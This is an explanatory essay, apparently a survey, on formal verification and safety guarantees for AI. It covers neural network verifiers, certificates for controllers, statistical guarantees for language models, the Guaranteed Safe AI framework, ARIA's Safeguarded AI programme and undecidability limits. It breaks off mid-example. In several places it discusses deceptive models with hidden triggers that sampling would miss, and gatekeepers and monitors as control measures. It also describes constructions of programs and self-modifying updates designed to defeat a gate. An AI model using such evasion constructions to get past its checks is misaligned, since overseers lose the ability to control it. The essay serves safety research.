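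Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes the networks less accurate. One such CIFAR-10 network in the competition report classifies 83.5% of test images correctly. With up to 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN could confirm that 66.0% of the images were both classified correctly and robust to changes of 2/255. A similar network classified 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could confirm 35.5% as both correct and robust to changes of 8/255. Across six networks of this kind, the verifier ran out of time on about 5% of the 60,000 problems.

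Users also have to trust the verifier, which is a large program with bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers, and even the winner gave one. Many tools also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although computers round their results. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes verifying a mature tool directly as close to infeasible, and recommends having the tool output evidence for a much smaller program to check. Researchers have built such a checker for the verifier Marabou and proved the checker correct. But Ladner and colleagues treat such evidence as a long-term goal for the competition, so nothing like Lean's kernel has checked most of the 1,982 "proofs". Doing the whole verification in a proof assistant isn't practical yet, because merely writing the network down there may crash the proof assistant (Daggitt, 2026).

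### Certificates for controllers

If a network steers a machine, local robustness matters less than whether the machine ever reaches a dangerous state. Checking every possible future step by step would never end. Engineers can instead look for a certificate, an object that is hard to find but cheap to check and whose existence implies the property. One kind is a function $B$ of the machine's state that meets two conditions:

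- Whenever $B(s) \ge 0$, the state $s$ is safe.
- Whenever $B(s) \ge 0$, the controller's next action leads to a state $s'$ with $B(s') \ge 0$.

By induction, a machine that starts with $B \ge 0$ stays safe forever, even though the verifier checks only single steps. For a car driving towards a wall, $B$ could be the distance to the wall minus the car's stopping distance.

In harder cases, researchers train a neural network to serve as $B$. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes training certificates on samples of a system's behaviour, together with the controller if necessary, and then using a solver to check them against the full mathematical model. Training doesn't have to be reliable, because the solver, like Lean's kernel, rejects bad output. The method also works for computer chips. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, 2024) reports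 that the method outperformed the best academic and commercial tools on a set of standard hardware designs.

The competition's control problems were small enough for the best tools to solve all of them. In one set, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled 80 problems about whether a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor drone stable, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. The drone's state was six numbers. Its equations of motion were a small network trained to approximate the physics, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as that approximation holds. An assistant that talks to people has no comparable equations, which is why advocates of guaranteed safe AI emphasize world models so heavily.

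### Statistical guarantees for language models

Large language models are far too large to verify exactly, but sampling works at any size. Engineers define a probability distribution over prompts, draw prompts from it independently and count the failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ samples is $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.003$ and $n = 1000$, this is about 5%. After 1,000 samples without a failure, the engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%.

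Singh, who works on certification at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, argues in *Formal Guarantees for Frontier AI* that researchers have been too quick to dismiss formal methods for frontier models. He presents methods for certifying secure code generation and the risk of catastrophic outputs in conversation, and claims that they generalise better than benchmarks and red-teaming. A guarantee for a whole distribution of inputs does cover more than a score on a fixed list of questions.

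However, a statistical guarantee holds only for the distribution of prompts the engineers chose, so it may not hold for prompts an attacker chooses. Sampling can also miss rare failures. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, 1,000 samples have about a 0.1% chance of including such a prompt. A model that behaved well until it saw some unusual trigger would almost certainly pass.

### Answers that come with proofs

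Another option is to leave the model unverified and check each answer. Amit and colleagues train self-proving models, which have to prove to a fixed verifier that an answer is correct. Suppose a model gives 53 as the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159. The verifier can check that 53 divides both numbers. If the model also supplies the equation 212 − 159 = 53, the verifier can confirm that no larger number divides both, because any common divisor must also divide their difference.

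*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes guarantees that hold against every strategy a model might use from those that bound only the average error. A fixed verifier can give the stronger guarantee, so a deceptive model has no more chance than an honest one of getting a false answer accepted. AI-written Lean proofs are by far the most successful example of this approach.

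For most questions, though, nobody knows how to write the verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) tries to avoid this problem by training the verifier as well. This extends the idea to tasks without an exact test of correctness, but the guarantee then depends on how well the verifier has learned to verify.

### Proofs from a network's internals

Branch and bound treats a network as arbitrary arithmetic, but someone who understands how the network works may be able to prove the same property with far fewer cases. Gross and colleagues (2024) did this for small transformers that pick the largest number from a list, proving lower bounds on their accuracy. *Neural Interactive Proofs* acknowledges that this approach gives stronger guarantees than its own, but says it does not yet scale to the models and problems the paper studies.

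*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies verification to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much each word draws on the others. A head's weights always add up to 1, and using this fact can make a proof succeed where considering each weight's range separately would fail. In one example, three weights lie in the ranges 0.5–0.7, 0.3–0.5 and 0.2–0.4. The ranges alone would allow the first and second weights to tie at 0.5. But the three lowest values already add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is the largest.

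The team then tested two heads in the language model GPT-2 that earlier researchers had given the same label because both attend to repeated names. With the smallest perturbation, they could certify that the main target stayed the same in all 60 test sentences for one head, but in only one sentence for the other. Inspecting single inputs would miss this difference.

The perturbations were tiny changes to the numbers that represent each word. The team estimates that a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3–7% of the way to the nearest different word. Neither head passed at 0.002, so the certificates do not cover changing even one word. Results that span several layers are weaker than a proof because they also rely on an error estimate from sampling, which the team multiplies by a safety factor, though 450 checks found no counterexamples. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the team certified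 41.1% of cases, taking about 45 minutes per sample, and a search for counterexamples suggested that up to 90.9% might be certifiable. Other researchers have given up on proof for large networks and instead try to estimate their behaviour heuristically.

### No formal statement of "does not deceive"

Faster verifiers would not solve the main problem for alignment, which is that all of these tools need an exact property to check and nobody has a formal statement of "does not deceive". Requiring true outputs wouldn't be enough, because an honest model can be mistaken and a deceptive one can mislead people with carefully chosen truths. Deception in the ordinary sense involves what the speaker believes and what they want the listener to believe, and nobody knows how to identify either reliably in the weights of a large model. Proving local robustness wouldn't rule out deception either, since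 a model that told the same lie however a user phrased the question would pass.

Researchers could try to define the property through a probe, a small classifier trained to detect when a model internally represents a sentence as false. They might then prove that the model never asserts a sentence that the probe flags. But the theorem would be about the probe, and only experiments could show whether the probe tracks what the model believes.

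Supporters of narrower properties would reply that engineers don't need to define deception to prevent much of the harm. Singh considers certification of specific risks a necessary foundation for trustworthy systems and calls for substantial investment in it. The designers of the competition's text benchmark suggest using small verified classifiers as filters for larger systems. One of their classifiers detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, which matters because EU law requires chatbots to disclose this. The other deals with medical questions. For each sentence, the verifier had to prove that the classifier also recognises a range of rewordings. The best tools settled all 1,080 problems, and the property failed in 662. Finding those failures is useful, but a proof in the other 418 cases would show only that the filter recognises the question, which the chatbot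 could still answer falsely.

The case for proving narrower properties is strongest where the harm is visible in the output, as with code that contains a known type of security flaw. It is much weaker for advice that looks reasonable but steers a person towards a bad decision. Each certified property blocks one way for a deceptive model to do damage, but an engineer has to think of that property first, and a capable model may find other ways.

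## The guaranteed safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework for specifying harm itself, rather than ruling out bad outputs one property at a time. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. Under the framework, an AI system is guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components: a world model, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The guarantee can be a formal proof that the system always meets the specification, or something weaker, such as an upper bound on the probability of failure or an estimate of that bound that becomes accurate with enough computation.

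*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues for such guarantees because test results depend on conditions that may change. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, it is probably safe on the same roads with the same traffic. But people may drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them. The paper compares AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and engineers brought the rate below 0.4% per decade once they had a better theory of structures.

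### The claim as a formula

Let $\pi$ be the system's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, given everything it has observed and done so far. The world model $m$ takes a state of the world and an action, and gives probabilities for what happens next. If the designers can't justify a single set of probabilities, the model may include several. For example, the designers of a household robot may have no idea how likely someone is to step into its path. The model can allow for someone stepping in or staying clear without assigning a probability to either, and the verifier has to show that the robot is safe in both cases.

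Let $F(\pi, m)$ be the set of all probability distributions over futures that the model allows if the system follows $\pi$, and let $\delta$ be the largest acceptable risk. When the specification concerns harm, the claim is

$$P(\text{harm}) \le \delta \quad \text{for every } P \in F(\pi, m).$$

The formula bounds the probability of harm according to $m$, so it says something about the real world only if $m$ does.

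"Harm" also needs a definition. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest one that scores every outcome between 0 and 1 and sets a default score for the situation. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and some alternative action would have led to a better one. Suppose a care robot drops a patient's medicine and she misses a dose. She ends up worse off than the default, and would have been fine if the robot had held on, so the robot harmed her. If the robot fails to bring her flowers, she might have been happier with them, but she is no worse off than the default, so it did not harm her. The definition handles both cases sensibly, but somebody has to choose the scores and the default. Dalrymple and colleagues say that applying it in a complex world model would be "to put it mildly, a challenge".

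### How strong each component can be

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked, regardless of how hard they would be to build. The table gives examples from each scale.

| Component | Scale | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0–5 | Level 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Level 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | Level 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
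| Specification | 0–7 | Level 2: rules in ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI system | Level 4: logical formulas that rely on neural networks to recognise some human concepts | Level 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0–10 | Level 1: ad hoc tests | Level 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | Level 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure, for instance from a formal proof |

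*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* holds that strong guarantees need a verifier of at least level 8, which can report after a limited time how much it has left uncovered. Level 10 adds that people can read and check the proof themselves, though according to the paper, level 9 is enough for formal proofs that a small trusted program can check. At level 5 of the world-model scale, there is no world model, and the system has to meet its specification in every possible world, which is feasible only for modest specifications.

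A high grade for one component doesn't make up for a low grade in another. A level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator shows only what would happen in the simulator. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* predicts that engineers will mix grades within one system, with rigorous models of its sensors and looser ones of the people around it. It says engineers probably couldn't write the whole model by hand for a system that deals with people or the economy. Language models might instead write it as readable programs for experts to audit. Another option is to train networks to weigh many candidate theories against the data, so that the system is less likely to be confidently wrong in a new situation.

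### The gatekeeper

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, turned the framework into a plan for a programme at ARIA. He called the central idea a gatekeeper, which works as follows:

1. AI models of roughly human ability help experts write the world model and the specification, and people review every change.
2. A possibly far more capable AI system trains a controller for the task and searches for a certificate that the controller meets the specification.
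3. A small proof checker, itself formally verified, examines the certificate. The controller goes into use only if the certificate passes.

His sample specification requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. This excludes accidents that would have happened anyway, but it also permits the controller to do nothing while people come to harm. For an electricity grid that needs constant adjustment, doing nothing might cause a blackout, so almost any controller would look good by comparison.

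A gatekeeper can also check each action as the system runs, an option Dalrymple cites. Before the main controller acts, the verifier must prove that a simple backup controller would still very likely be able to bring the system to a safe state afterwards. If the proof fails or takes too long, the backup takes over, and the proof from the previous step has already shown that it can very likely reach a safe state from there. For a self-driving car, the backup might only be able to pull over and stop. The main controller can be fully opaque, since the safety argument depends on the backup and the world model.

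### When the model leaves something out

Here is an invented example. An AI system controls the chlorine dose at a city's waterworks, and its developers prove that the chance of it poisoning anyone in a given year is at most one in a million according to their world model. The model covers the pumps, the pipes and the chemistry. It assumes that staff will go on testing the water by hand, though in reality they might come to trust the system and stop. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model omits something of this kind, and that the chance of poisoning would then be 10%. The real risk is

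$$0.99 \times 0.000001 + 0.01 \times 0.1 \approx 0.001,$$

or about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the proven figure. A better proof would hardly help. If the developers brought the proven bound down to one in a billion, the total would still be about one in a thousand, whereas halving the chance of an omission would halve it. To get the risk from omissions down to one in a million, they would have to be 99.999% sure that they had left out nothing of the kind.

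Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend including uncertainty about the model in the model. The verifier at the waterworks would then calculate a risk of one in a thousand, which better reflects that uncertainty. But the 1% still has to come from someone's judgement, because it can't be derived by proof.

The proposal also includes a formula for how errors build up over time. If the model has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, then a policy proved safe for $n$ steps will meet its specification in the real world with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For a controller that makes one decision per second, with $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, the guaranteed probability is about 92% for a day but only 7.5% for a 30-day month. The true probability could be much higher, because most errors in a model do no harm. But because the guarantee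 weakens with time, the proposal suggests approving a system for a limited period and then verifying it again.

They also recommend monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong, and switching to a backup if any appear. If a monitor at the waterworks caught nine omissions in ten before anyone came to harm, the risk would fall to about one in ten thousand. But it would have to measure the right things. Sensors on the pumps, for example, wouldn't show that the staff had stopped testing. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless "if you believed that we had a guarantee!" That is a fair complaint about the name, but both measures are still useful because the proof deals with failures inside the model and the monitor catches some of those outside it.

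### Modelling the relevant part of the world

The proposal can work only if engineers can model the relevant part of the world, specify harm and find proofs, and if developers accept the resulting limits on their systems. Critics have disputed all of these premises.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, disputes the premise about modelling. He says that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything close to complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he argues, it would be hard to obtain models and data about starting conditions accurate enough to prove strong guarantees about the real world. He finds it puzzling that leading advocates have mostly dismissed limits that engineers have understood for decades. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, whom the framework paper thanks for feedback, says that the proposals in biology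 would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, when scientists don't yet know what much of human RNA does.

Steve Omohundro, one of the framework's authors, replied to Dickson that general relativity and the Standard Model of particle physics together give physicists a complete account of the laws behind everyday events. Each branch of engineering also has formal models of its own field. Engineers can design systems with verification in mind, so they don't have to verify whatever system they are given.

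The point about physics doesn't answer Dickson's argument about starting conditions. According to the framework paper itself, even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, since whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody could deduce from physics alone. Omohundro's point about design is much stronger, but it applies only to things people design, such as locks and processors, and not to the human body or the economy.

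A program's surroundings can be hard to model even when everything involved is software. Another commenter on Dickson's post contrasted proving that a program is secure with proving that it is no threat to anything else. A series of innocent-looking requests might trigger a bug in a database server somewhere on the internet, and the second kind of proof would have to account for that bug even if nobody had found it yet.

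Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general reply to the claim that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI system could take over only by carrying out complicated plans reliably, so if such systems are possible, accurate enough world models must be possible too. This doesn't quite follow. An attacker needs a model good enough to find one plan that works, while the verifier needs one good enough to exclude every harmful plan. The attacker's model can also be an opaque network, whereas people have to be able to audit the verifier's. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and it helps regulators who want to challenge the assumptions.

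### Specifying harm

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour through software, data and rules has fundamental limits, not just practical ones, and bases part of the case on information theory. The proposal itself describes much of the practical difficulty. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on countless facts about the person who follows it, so the specification would need an extremely detailed world model. Developers could instead forbid only advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but they would then need a way to read its beliefs, which is itself an problem. They could also use a measurable stand-in for harm, such as the number of complaints, but a capable system might keep complaints low while doing harm, for instance by discouraging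 people from complaining.

The authors reply that specifying the safety of a whole system is sometimes easier than specifying that of its parts. Engineers can specify that a car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can define exactly which images show one. Other useful specifications are simpler still, such as that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials, that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens, or that AI chips work only in a permitted location. AI systems could also help people compare two draft specifications by finding cases where they give different results.

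When another commenter asked Omohundro whether he could prove that a system like the human brain would always act safely, he retreated to this narrower goal, saying he was focused on protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI systems. An untrusted AI system could help by supplying designs with checkable proofs. This plan is sensible, but it leaves out harms that work through people. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the proposal as meant partly for AI systems that could model and exploit human psychology. A commenter on the essay asked how anyone would write a specification that excludes such exploitation, or a model of human psychology cautious enough to prove that a system meets it, and nobody has shown how to do either.

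### Finding the proofs

The premise that engineers can find proofs has gained the most support since 2024. Omohundro told Dickson that several experts expected AI systems to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and AI systems now write Lean proofs of research-level mathematics. Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested a fairly safe way to train such a system. It would learn only mathematics and computer science and interact only with a theorem prover, so it would know little about the world and have few ways to affect it. The general-purpose models that write many of today's proofs do not have these safety restrictions.

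Large neural networks are still hard to prove things about, since even the best verifiers fail on many small transformers. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes verifying ordinary code instead of the network. In his example, a network learned to add numbers, an automated tool extracted the algorithm as Python code, and his group used the verification language Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly. He calls this a toy example. The method worked because the network had learned a short algorithm. A language model's knowledge of how to write a persuasive letter may have no short equivalent, and even if it did, nobody would have a specification to verify it against.

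The other option is to train the network and its certificate together, as researchers already do for small controllers, but that requires equations that describe whatever the network controls.

### Getting developers to accept the constraint

Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but he says it is no substitute for work on AI safety. He argues that developers would be uncompetitive if they had to do this instead of building generally capable AI. The reader who asked about human psychology also asked what share of economically valuable work the gatekeeper could handle.

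Tegmark argues that building artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as companies may not sell drugs without them. Dalrymple hoped that developers and governments would agree to limits on AI out of self-interest. In his simplified game-theoretic model, they would commit to using superhuman AI only inside verified systems if the restricted period lasted less than 15 years and the restricted systems delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI during that time. A shared proof checker would help, since rivals could check each other's certificates without trusting each other. But the model's payoffs are assumptions, and a developer who expects to win a race might not accept only 5% of the value.

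### ARIA's original programme

ARIA put £59 million behind the Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024 with Dalrymple as its director. ARIA compared the guarantees it wanted with those that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. Dalrymple organised the work in three areas, each meant to refute a particular objection:

- **Scaffolding**, to answer the claim that nobody can formally specify real-world safety. Researchers would build a language for world models, specifications and certificates that experts in other fields could use.
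- **Machine learning**, to answer the claim that provably safe systems would be uncompetitive. A team would train a controller that had proven safety bounds and outperformed uncertified ones, at least in simulation.
- **Applications**, to answer the claim that nobody would use such systems. Teams would put one to work in an organisation, for example to balance an electricity grid or manage a supply chain.

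This was a well-designed test, because failure in any area would have been informative. But Dalrymple wanted favourable applications, which scientists already understood in principle, which were difficult because they had many components, and which were not too sensitive to starting conditions. Success would therefore have provided little evidence about whether people or cells could be modelled.

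### The change of course

ARIA stopped the machine-learning part before it had properly begun. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple says that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would soon arrive anyway, and that ARIA would probably not select a team. When he mentioned this, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the work immediately, and they did.

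ARIA then dropped its planned call for applications in physical systems such as grids, but let the smaller projects already under way finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way of giving people access to AI than a general-purpose chat service. That depended on the hypothesis that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available, since a gatekeeper cannot protect anyone from a model that people can use without it. ARIA now considers that hypothesis false.

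By May 2026 Dalrymple had become a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, another of the framework's authors, had taken over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, a new version of the programme's thesis, Ammann writes that ARIA moved the £18 million meant for machine learning into tools because AI had progressed faster than expected. She adds that the programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI instead, because international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely to come in time.

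The tools are for many AI agents writing models, specifications and proofs in parallel. The goals include a database that accepts a theorem only if its proof passes a check, and software that helps people review specifications. Applications now start with cybersecurity, where DARPA's helicopter project had already shown that verified software can resist skilled attackers. Dalrymple's leading idea in November was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. In a call open until 1 July 2026, ARIA offered funding to teams that would build and verify security-critical components, and to other teams that would try to break them.

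The published results are mostly groundwork. On its page, ARIA highlights a team led by the start-up HASH that interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses. The team is working with industrial partners, but the page describes no deployed system with a proven safety bound. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

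The change of course is evidence against the premise that developers will accept the constraint soon enough to matter. It is much weaker evidence about the technical premises. ARIA dropped the machine-learning work because it expected AI companies to develop the abilities themselves, which if anything supports the premise about finding proofs. But it also cancelled the larger physical projects that would have tested whether experts can model and specify a messy real system. Dickson's objection has less force in cybersecurity, where much of the relevant world is software and the specifications are often clearer. Some critics had already called this part of the agenda worthwhile, including a commenter on Ammann's essay who thought little else in the agenda could be salvaged.

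Ammann lists several questions the programme has yet to answer. She does not know how quickly the methods will spread from cybersecurity to other kinds of engineering, or who will maintain the open-source tools after 2027. The most important question for alignment is how far the programme can rely on the AI agents that do the work. The agents help write the specifications and world models, and the proof checker won't catch an omission in them. Ammann says the programme's gains from AI agents still depend on how aligned and reliable the agents are, and she is watching whether it is safe to assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

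## What no verifier can prove

AI systems will probably keep getting better at finding proofs, but two theorems of mathematical logic limit what any prover can do. Rice's theorem (1953) applies to verifiers that must check arbitrary programs. Löb's theorem (1955) concerns whether a theory can be used to prove that its own proofs are sound, which matters for an agent judging a successor that reasons the same way. Neither theorem shows that guaranteeing an AI system's safety is impossible, though people sometimes cite such results as evidence that it is.

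### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem says that for any non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property. A property of behaviour, such as never outputting a password, depends only on what the program does with each input, including whether it runs forever, and not on how the code is written, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

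The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will halt. Suppose a program $H$ could. Someone could then write a program $D$ that takes a program's code and runs $H$ to check whether that program halts when given its own code. $D$ loops forever if $H$ outputs yes and stops if $H$ outputs no. $H$'s output is therefore wrong when $D$ is given its own code.

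Suppose a checker could always decide some non-trivial property. Let $Z$ be a program that runs forever and outputs nothing. Assume $Z$ has the property (if it doesn't, use the opposite property instead), and pick a program $Q$ that lacks it. To find out whether a program $M$ halts on an input $w$, write a program $R$ that runs $M$ on $w$, ignores the result, and then does whatever $Q$ would do.

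- If $M$ never halts on $w$, then $R$ never gets past that step. It behaves like $Z$, so it has the property.
- If $M$ halts on $w$, then $R$ behaves like $Q$, so it lacks the property.

The checker's answer about $R$ would therefore settle whether $M$ halts, which no algorithm can always do.

Rice's theorem rules out any single algorithm that is right about every program. People can still prove things about a particular program, such as insertion sort, or build a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". The theorem also doesn't apply to a single pass through an ordinary neural network, which always finishes and has finitely many possible inputs. The obstacle there is the amount of computation needed to check them. An AI agent that writes and runs its own code is much closer to the kind of program the theorem covers.

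### Judging code that an AI system has written

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. The paper assumes that the programs have unlimited time and memory, that the rules concern only visible behaviour, and that a computer can check the evidence for each verdict in finite time. If the rule is that a program must never perform a certain operation, the gatekeeper can eventually catch every violator by running it, but no system of certificates can cover every safe program without also covering some unsafe ones. If the rule is instead that a program must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it holds, or that it must eventually answer every request, the gatekeeper can't certify all the violations either.

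One of his examples is a short program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying it as safe would require proving the conjecture, which is still an open problem.

Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given gatekeeper will never approve. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the gatekeeper would accept, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A gatekeeper that never certifies an unsafe program can't certify this one, so the search never succeeds and the program does no harm. The program is only slightly longer than the gatekeeper's checking code. An improved gatekeeper may approve this program, but there will be another safe program that it never approves.

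Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, apply the same trick to systems that modify themselves. An automated gate must accept real improvements and reject all other updates. A candidate update can run the gate on itself, then perform badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this part is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They add that randomizing does not help a gate that must still be right at least two-thirds of the time on every update. Keeping the gate's code secret makes such an update harder to find, but the update still exists.

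### Building systems to be verifiable

The standard reply, which Omohundro gave Dickson, is that engineers can design systems with verification in mind. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024; published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025) develops this reply. Melo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system always satisfies a given judge, a function that approves or rejects each output. But developers can start from components they have proved acceptable and combine them in ways that preserve that property. Melo and colleagues also want every AI system to be guaranteed to halt. The judge can then check each finished output, and a harmless default can replace any it rejects.

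This guarantees outputs that the judge approves, but the judge has to be right, and Melo and colleagues say that defining it is the main practical difficulty. Halting also helps less than they suggest. Pérez-Acle describes a program that always halts. Given a number $n$, it outputs 1 if another program $M$ has stopped within $n$ steps, and 0 otherwise. It outputs 0 for every $n$ only if $M$ runs forever, so no algorithm can decide whether it does so for every $M$. Melo and colleagues avoid the problem for neural networks by fixing the size of the input, but then checking every $L$-bit input takes $2^L$ runs. Their example of a tractable limit on running time is $2^{80}$ steps, which would take about 38 million years at a billion steps per second.

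Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues against the appeal to finite machines using Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which says that no algorithm can list exactly the logical sentences that hold in every finite structure. He concedes that a verifier can check one fixed finite system, at least in principle, but argues that a system that rewrites itself might turn into any other. He concludes that lasting safety can be certified only for a system that has stopped changing its behaviour. This goes too far if it is meant to cover every restricted design. A web service that accepts new features only with a proof that they never write outside the service's own folder can keep that property while gaining features for years. Gumbau Mezquita would fairly count the restriction as a loss of generality, but many developers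 could accept it.

The difficulty remains even if a program may run for only $T$ steps. A gatekeeper can then settle what the program does by running it for $T$ steps. But Pérez-Acle proves that any gatekeeper that is always right must take roughly that long on some programs, because a program can run the gatekeeper on its own code and do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts. So in the worst case, inspecting code with perfect reliability is no faster than running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage.

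Tests with a time limit can also mislead when a system improves itself repeatedly. Moser and colleagues construct such a case. With ten tasks, for example, the original program solves all ten, but too slowly to score any points. Each update makes the program fast on one task and unable to do another. After five updates, its score has risen from 0 to 5, but it can solve only five of the ten tasks. A test with a longer limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend running one occasionally.

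These limits seem to matter little for random programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short ones and found that about 1.6% were unsafe. Among the programs he could classify, a 128-step test missed no unsafe ones. The trouble comes from programs designed to exploit the limits, which a misaligned AI system might well build. But a gatekeeper that refuses everything without a valid proof would reject those programs. The Linux kernel already works this way with eBPF extensions, running only those that its verifier can prove safe.

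The standard reply therefore still holds. Even *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) accepts that the computational limits do not make every restricted system hard to verify. Pérez-Acle supports the reply by proving that a gatekeeper can meet all its obligations if it has a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none it must refuse. He also proves that a sound gatekeeper will always reject some safe programs. Nobody has shown that those programs include many that people would want, so the loss could be trivial or very large.

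Judging updates statistically instead also has limits. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) considers a gate that estimates whether each update is safe. The gate must keep accepting good updates, while its chances of accepting a bad one must add up to a finite total over an endless series. In the paper's model, a classifier can't meet both requirements for the risk budgets the paper considers relevant in practice, but a verifier can keep up steady progress. This favors proofs if developers can get the capabilities they want from systems built for verification, a question on which Rice's theorem has no bearing.

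### Löb's theorem

Designing for verification doesn't remove the obstacle that comes from Löb's theorem, which arises even when an agent knows its successor's code completely. Let $T$ be Peano arithmetic or a stronger theory whose axioms a program can list, and write $\Box P$ for the sentence "$T$ proves $P$". Löb's theorem says:

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \Box P \rightarrow P, \text{ then } T \text{ proves } P.$$

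By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove $\Box P \rightarrow P$ only for sentences $P$ that it proves anyway, even though the formula means only that $P$ is true if $T$ proves it. If $P$ is "0 = 1", the theorem implies that a consistent $T$ can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The proof uses three facts about $\Box$:

- If $T$ proves $A$, then $T$ proves $\Box A$, because $T$ can check a finite proof.
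- $T$ proves that if $\Box(A \rightarrow B)$ and $\Box A$, then $\Box B$.
- $T$ proves $\Box A \rightarrow \Box\Box A$.

Gödel's method of encoding sentences as numbers also provides a sentence $L$ that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then $P$". More exactly, $T$ proves that $L$ is equivalent to $\Box L \rightarrow P$. The argument then goes as follows:

1. $T$ proves $L \rightarrow (\Box L \rightarrow P)$. By the first two facts, it also proves $\Box L \rightarrow (\Box\Box L \rightarrow \Box P)$.
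2. By the third fact, $\Box L$ implies $\Box\Box L$, so $T$ proves $\Box L \rightarrow \Box P$.
3. We assumed that $T$ proves $\Box P \rightarrow P$. It therefore proves $\Box L \rightarrow P$.
4. That is equivalent to $L$, so $T$ proves $L$. By the first fact it proves $\Box L$, and step 3 then gives $P$.

The argument uses no arithmetic beyond those facts and the sentence $L$. Game theorists and computer scientists use logics of knowledge and belief to model agents. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard ones become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences like $L$, and proposes two weaker logics that avoid the problem.

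### An agent that builds a copy of itself

Suppose agent A operates the floodgates of a dam. It takes an action only if $T$ proves that the action will not flood the valley. Engineers offer A a faster computer, on which an exact copy of A, called B, would take over. Starting B is an action, so A must first prove in $T$ that the valley will not flood with B in charge.

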